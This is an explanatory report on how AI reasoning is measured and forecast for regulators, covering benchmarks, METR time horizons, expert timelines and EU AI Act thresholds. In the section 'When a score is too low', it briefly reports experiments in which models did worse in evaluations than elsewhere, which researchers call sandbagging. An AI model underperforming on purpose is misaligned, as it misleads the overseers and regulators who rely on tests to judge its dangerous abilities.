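An unintended rule matters most when it fails on new cases. Mondorf and colleagues therefore gave each of their puzzles ten test grids instead of the usual few. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, those two figures would have been about equal. If its successes had been spread at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. The results fall between these extremes,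 as one would expect if the model often found only part of a rule, though careless slips would also reduce the number of puzzles with all ten grids right. The study tested only models that anyone can download, which are some months behind the leading ones.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small model from scratch on these puzzles alone. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle and 77% with 24, which is more than any of the large models got with three. The model is about 1,500 times smaller than Qwen3.5-27B and can do nothing except these puzzles, so its high score shows how much practice can achieve without general reasoning.

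### Changes of wording and longer tasks

If a model has learned the usual form of a question instead of the reasoning behind it, a small change to the question can lead it to a wrong answer. For example, if a baker sells 30 loaves in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, six of them slightly burnt, the baker has sold 50 loaves. A solver used to school exercises, where every number matters, may subtract the six. Bengio and colleagues report that irrelevant details like this can significantly lower models' accuracy in mathematics.

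People are easily misled too, so a fair test has to give them the same altered questions. Researchers have done this with letter-string analogies, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Beger and colleagues recount that GPT-3 reached human-level accuracy on these in 2023, but that later studies found variations that lowered accuracy for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but not for people. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Testers should vary the wording and report the spread of scores, since a single wording may happen to suit the model.

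Some changes in a model's reliability don't show up in benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

Long tasks are also difficult because small errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A second system would need to get 99.8% of the steps right to reach 80%. The two would get nearly the same score on a short test, although the second is more than twice as likely to complete the long task.

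In late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that took people just over two hours, but they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. If errors had occurred at a constant rate, the systems should have reached 80% on tasks of about 40 minutes, which suggests that some tasks were much harder for them than others of the same length. Leading systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A regulator still has to choose which success rate counts, because the same system could handle two-hour tasks by one standard and only 25-minute tasks by the other.

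### Tests and paid work

Most benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a known answer. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, deal with missing information and produce something another person can use. A test that only runs code, for example, doesn't measure its documentation, formatting or quality. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent's working code still needed a good deal of human effort on all three before anyone could use it in a real project.

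*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tried to measure the difference using 240 online freelance projects from 23 fields. When the index came out in October, the best AI agents could automate fewer than 3% of the projects. Models at the time already scored above 80% on graduate-level science questions.

That result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what the systems of December 2026 can do. It also doesn't measure reasoning alone. An agent could plan a design project well and still fail because it couldn't operate the software or notice a flaw in the finished picture. Such failures matter as much as poor reasoning to a regulator concerned with job losses, but they may matter less to one concerned with dangerous advice, since a person could carry out the plan.

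Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Bengio and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

### When a score is too low

So far the errors have mostly made AI look better than it is, but tests can also hide ability. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero.

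Critics replied that some of the failures came from the test. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models had to write out every move, and the full list for the tallest towers exceeded their output limit, so a model could know the method and still fail. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. But the output limit doesn't explain everything, because the models began to write less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even though they had room to write more. The study showed that the models had trouble carrying out long procedures, but it couldn't show that they lacked the underlying idea.

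Beger and colleagues found a clearer case of hidden ability when they gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures:

| Model, with tools | Correct answers | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so part of their apparent weakness in reasoning was due to poor vision. The same study found that scores overstated the models' grasp of the ideas when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

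A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Bengio and colleagues point out that performance depends so heavily on the examples and instructions a system is given that testers can't be confident it is unable to do something dangerous. In some experiments, models have also done worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The case that AI has reached human level

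Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have general intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They use the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either.

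Chen and colleagues also say that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do, because we never look inside people's heads to check that they understand. On this view, no single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two.

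Mathematics has since provided evidence close to the third level. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later produced a version of the proof that a computer could check. Ordinary contamination can't explain these results, because there was no published answer for the models to memorize.

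Judging how well a model reasons requires counting its attempts as well as its successes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that it solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). No mathematician could match that across so many fields, which is strong evidence of mathematical ability. But at that success rate, one famous proof doesn't tell us how the same model will do on the next problem.

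Forecasting draws on a wider range of knowledge. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict real events that both people and machines can enter, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Luck affects any one contest, but Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives a steadier comparison. Ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

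### What the critics dispute

Some critics reject judging intelligence by behaviour. In the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible conversation. It would talk as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argued that when we credit other people with intelligence, we rely partly on knowing that they are built like us.

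The table shows that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It is less persuasive as an account of current AI, because nobody could have entered the proof of an unsolved conjecture in the table in advance.

A more practical objection is that the same behaviour supports different conclusions about people and machines. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn an office job, because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The general factor in AI scores is derived mostly from benchmark questions, so a medal is weaker evidence that a model could do the office job. Chen and colleagues answer this in part by asking for evidence from many fields, but exams and conversations leave out much of what people do.

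In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that general intelligence originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks doesn't establish it. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models remained confident.

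Later results in mathematics have weakened part of their case. They dismissed AI's early solutions to Erdős problems as rapid searches through existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems were obscure. But by July 2026, an AI model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged it very unlikely that brute force would have found it. Their economic evidence is also weak. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but businesses can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

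Whether success in mathematics carries over to other fields is harder to settle. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's interviews with experts, explains that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, because each attempt gives a clear training signal. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure which decision was responsible. The forecasting results are some evidence against a sharp divide between these kinds of task, since questions about world events can't be checked instantly. But each of those questions eventually gets a definite answer, so the results don't show how AI performs where experts never agree on one.

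AISI's experts also pointed to learning on the job. A new employee picks up an organisation's aims and habits over months, whereas a model doesn't normally change after release unless its developer retrains it. Chen and colleagues reply that slow learning doesn't make the resulting ability any less real. Their reply is fair if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not under Chollet's definition. It also doesn't address jobs that nobody has trained the system to do. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models can now learn a new game quickly, but a game is much shorter than a job.

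AISI's list should be read with caution. Most of the experts named a lack of original insight as a major shortcoming, but AI's work in mathematics in 2026 has made that claim outdated, at least in that field.

The remaining objection is that AI's abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of language models that correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Few people know both countries well either, so a gap like this doesn't rule out general intelligence. But it counts against the claim that a model can do *almost all* the tasks a person can, if "a person" includes people in Ethiopia.

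The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a similar problem with the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks people can do, but say it is biased to require tasks that involve controlling a body. Leaving those tasks out makes their conclusion easier to defend but narrower. Among the remaining tasks, the best systems of December 2026 outperform nearly everyone in mathematics and match professional forecasters on questions with definite answers. There is much less evidence that they do as well at work that takes months to learn or has no agreed standard of success.

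### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Mathematics also places a limit on what we can ask of any reasoning system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties, as they define them:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
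- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. Suppose we ask an AI system, A, whether various computer programs always stop or might run forever. We then write a program called G. Its input is another program, P, together with what is supposed to be a record of A examining P. G works as follows:

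1. If the record isn't a genuine run of A on P, G stops.
2. If the record doesn't end with A concluding that P always stops, G stops.
3. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input that G received, waits for the result, and gives a different one.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has confirmed will stop. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can't confirm it. If it did, we could give G a copy of itself and the record of A's verdict. In step 3, G would then run itself on its own input and give a different result from the one it gives, which is impossible.

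Allowing some uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and state probabilities accurate to within 25 percentage points. For any such system, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but the system always declines to answer when asked about it. They prove a similar result for checking whether a program will ever do something harmful.

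The theorem is correct but shows less about AI than the paper's title might suggest. Its definition of human level is extremely strict, because a system fails if a person can provably solve even one problem that it can't. Under a definition based on average performance, a contrived program like G would hardly matter. The human advantage also comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate, and a second AI system could make the same assumption and give the same proof. That second system would have its own version of G, but Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines in general.

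The theorem also doesn't limit how well current systems can reason, since they make mistakes and so don't meet its definition of accuracy. It does rule out a legal standard requiring a system that people know to be free of error and that also solves every problem a person can provably solve. It doesn't rule out a limit on the error rate for a stated set of tasks.

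## Forecasting when AI will match human reasoning

A regulator who sets a threshold is usually writing a rule for systems that don't exist yet. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. If AI followed its long-run trend over those years, the length of the software tasks it could handle grew about 900-fold. A law written without accounting for such growth may cover almost every model by the time officials can enforce it.

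Most forecasters fit a trend to a measure of AI ability and extend it to the level they regard as human. They rely heavily on two measures, one expressed in units of human working time and another that has no human reference point.

### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

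METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four counts as two hours long. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve like the one in ADeLe, with human time in place of demand levels:

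log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is 0, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*. Suppose *t* is in minutes, *a* is 4.2 and *b* is 0.6. Then log₂(*t*) is 7 and the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. For 80% success the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

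A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human experts were new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

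The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
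| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

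### Where the time horizon stops working

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which is why its confidence interval is so wide. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR called any result above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

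Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, its time-horizon estimates for recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. The first four rows of the table predate that correction.

The November update added longer tasks, but this made the human times used for comparison less reliable. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. A week-long horizon therefore depends largely on experts' estimates of how long the work would take people.

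ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which can't be checked with the public data.

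Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a curve that could bend. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but their result makes it risky to assume that the next few doublings will be as hard as the last few, because nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks that take months.

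The idea of a very long task may stop making sense. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one small fault, whereas a year-long project is usually a bundle of smaller jobs. If agents could divide such projects and keep good records, a system that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

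The largest doubt arises because METR's original tasks, like most benchmark tasks, include only work with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In November METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline on this task, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below the bar.

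In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on the work that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. At 80% success, he put the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated figures were 33 and 41 times higher. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam derived those figures from a different index instead of measuring them directly, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

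### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, rates models using benchmark scores, without measuring how long tasks take humans. It uses item-response theory, a set of methods that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

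A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−(C − D))), where C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. There are two benchmarks and three models, and not every model has taken both:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | – |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | – | 50% |

We can set the difficulty of the easy benchmark at 0. A score of 73% then gives X an ability of 1, and 88% gives Y an ability of 2. Y's 27% on the hard benchmark means that the benchmark is 1 unit above Y, at 3. Z scored 50% there, so its ability is also 3. Z is therefore 2 units ahead of X, although the two never took the same test. Real scores don't fit together so neatly, so a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

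This lets researchers track progress for years, because new benchmarks can replace saturated ones as long as some models have been tested on both. But the numbers are meaningful only relative to others on the same scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks, since the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon.

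Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show whether 166 is above or below a human expert. Researchers could, in principle, place people on the scale by having one group take enough of the same benchmarks. Despite its overall lead, Astra is weaker in software engineering, where it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

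A forecaster can extend the ECI's trend to predict when a model will reach a score such as 180. Predicting when AI will match people also requires deciding which score corresponds to human ability, and that decision brings back the errors the index had avoided. A high score does not guarantee competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

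### How errors move the date

With a steady doubling time, the forecast is simple:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(target level / today's level)

Suppose that in December 2026 the best model has a horizon of 32 hours, and that we count AI as matching people when the horizon reaches 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. That is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches the target in 24 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

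| Assumption | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 4 months | December 2028 |
| Today's level is really 8 hours | 8 | 4 months | August 2029 |
| Today's level is really 128 hours | 4 | 4 months | April 2028 |
| The target should be 8,192 hours | 8 | 4 months | August 2029 |
| The target should be 512 hours | 4 | 4 months | April 2028 |
| Doubling takes twice as long | 6 | 8 months | December 2030 |
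| Doubling takes half as long | 6 | 2 months | December 2027 |

A fourfold error in either the model's current level or the human level always moves the forecast date by two doublings, or eight months in this example. An error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so progress at half the assumed speed delays the date by two years. Choosing the wrong human comparison group therefore matters less when the target is distant, since even a large mistake shifts the forecast by less than a year. Errors in level matter relatively more as the model approaches the target. With one doubling left, halving the speed of progress would delay the date by four months, while a fourfold error in the model's current level could mean that it had already passed the target.

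METR's estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period measured. The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Six doublings would take 3.2 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.5 years at the fastest. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate, since METR's older task set gave 109 days for the period from 2024.

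We also don't know whether the fast rate will last or whether it applies to reasoning in general. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If Naam's 33-fold gap is right and work at OpenAI improves at the same rate as the benchmark, that work lags the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months in our example. Naam argues that work at OpenAI has been improving more slowly than the benchmark. If so, the lag will grow.

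*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

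By August the same forecasters had lost confidence in the target. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear which time horizon matched an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

Short-term forecasts have gone wrong too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. A model reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The November estimate of about a working week is close to the top of the January range and well below the March guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

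### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published some of the shortest timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They brought the date forward mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

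Their various methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from the same METR estimate and would all be wrong if it were, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three months earlier, in November, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Its forecasts may be wrong again, in either direction.

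The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position that month. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

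The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a 27 November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself quickly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers replace the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
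| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Rapid self-improvement takes AI past every expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Replacing AI researchers is a much smaller change than automating all work, so the 13 years between 2027 and 2040 do not measure how far Lifland and Erdil disagree. Definitions can move a date even further. In a 2023 survey of AI experts cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a single definition could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is too old to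 show what experts expect now, but it is still good evidence of how much the wording matters.

The remaining disagreement is about speed. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Erdil gives a similar outcome about a 20% chance, even with an extra year. The outcomes are defined differently, since AI could also surpass every expert through slower progress, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the estimates. Sarma and colleagues find more generally that people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

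Forecasters disagree about speed partly because they disagree about whether AI's contribution to AI research will compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating, which people often conflate. Davidson now expects automation considerably sooner but has become only moderately more confident about the acceleration. Better AI supplies more research labour, but researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could limit what the extra labour achieves. The speed-up so far suggests that this limit isn't severe yet, though it could become severe later.

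None of these forecasts is strictly about general reasoning. A regulator who wants to know when AI will reason as well as a specific group of people has to infer it from forecasts about research, jobs or expert performance, which also depend on memory, tools and cost. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to prepare for several possible futures and agree in advance on signs that would make them revise their plans. One sign they give is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own. If METR's latest estimate is roughly right, AI is one or two doublings in task length away from that.

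### The duty to forecast in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has made forecasting part of its rules for the most capable models. Companies can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, must divide each risk into tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities.

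Each company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) includes a section for these estimates in a sample safety framework based largely on the Code.

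Forecasting when a company's model will reach the next regulatory tier is easier than forecasting when AI will match human reasoning, because the company chooses a specific capability and knows its own training plans. But the next tier may be close, and measurement errors matter most when it is. If the tier is at four times the current level and capability doubles every four months, the company would forecast eight months. The model would instead take 16 months if the company's tests overstate the current level by a factor of four, and would already be there if they understate it by that much. A range is therefore more useful to the regulator than a single date, and the uncertainty is one reason to add a safety margin.

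Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The Code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. At METR's latest rate, models' time horizons would grow tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

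Evidence from models already in use could help correct these forecasts. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at the 17 July 2026 meeting of the Code's signatory taskforce, the Commission's AI Office discussed how information about how people use models and how the models behave could supplement the tests that companies run before release. Companies could compare that information with their earlier estimates to see whether their benchmarks had overstated performance on real work, as Naam believes, or had missed abilities that users later discovered.

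## How laws turn computing power and test scores into thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to, among other things, document how they built them and adopt a policy on copyright. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act describes both groups by what the models can do, so officials need a way to measure those capabilities.

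### Two definitions in the EU's AI Act

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It gives no number for either phrase. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (values set during training) should qualify if they were trained on a large amount of data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission instead used a rule of thumb based on computation, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

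The EU AI Act's test for systemic risk relies on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials therefore compare a model with other models and don't need a human baseline. But the standard rises whenever the best models improve, so a model that met it last year might not meet it this year, even though it could help with a cyberattack just as much as before.

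*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk group under Article 51. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with appropriate technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To decide this, the Commission uses criteria listed in an annex, including test results and the number of users.

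Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that leaves the rest of the Act unchanged.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how officials could measure capabilities directly. Two of the resulting studies, both from 2025, turn the definitions into calculations. Both are advisory and do not represent the Commission's position.

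### Measuring "significant generality"

Burden and colleagues tackled the first definition. They started with 14 mental abilities and kept the four they thought most relevant to whether a model is general-purpose:

- attention and search
- understanding and expressing ideas
- forming concepts and learning from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Each model gets an ability score in each domain from ADeLe, the method that finds the level of difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. The regulator then averages the scores and compares the result with a cut-off. Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 models and left the choice of cut-off to the authorities. Their averages put these models in or out of the law's scope:

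| Model | Average ability | Cut-off 3.5 | Cut-off 4.0 | Cut-off 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | In | In | In |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | In | In | Out |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | In | In | Out |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | In | In | Out |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | In | Out | Out |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | In | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | In | Out | Out |
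| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | In | Out | Out |
| Seven others | 0.57 to 2.85 | Out | Out | Out |
| **Models covered** | | **8** | **4** | **1** |

Raising the cut-off by half a point halves the list, and raising it by another half point leaves one model. Burden and colleagues favour a cut-off near 4.0 because they think it captures the models people would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their table, GPT-4o scores 0.10 below 4.0. It was the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, and people used it for tasks as different as recipes and computer code, so a cut-off that excludes it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 3(63).

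A lower cut-off, between 2.85 and 3.63, would also be safer because none of the 15 models scored in that range. Any cut-off there selects the same eight models, and a small measurement error would not change the list. At 4.0, a small error could move GPT-4o or the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model across the line. However, new models could fill the gap.

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all produce the same lists at these three cut-offs. They diverged sharply for GPT-5's AGI score because that score included a zero for storing memories. Burden and colleagues left memory out of their four domains, and the models they tested scored fairly evenly across those four.

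They also consider counting passes instead of averaging, for example by requiring a model to reach the cut-off in three of the four domains. The two rules can give different results. With a cut-off of 4.0, a model that scores 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.0 passes in three domains, but its average is 3.9. A model that scores 5.5, 5.5, 3.0 and 3.0 averages 4.25 but passes in only two. The first model is weak in one domain, while the second is strong in two and weak in the others, so counting passes seems closer to what "generality" means.

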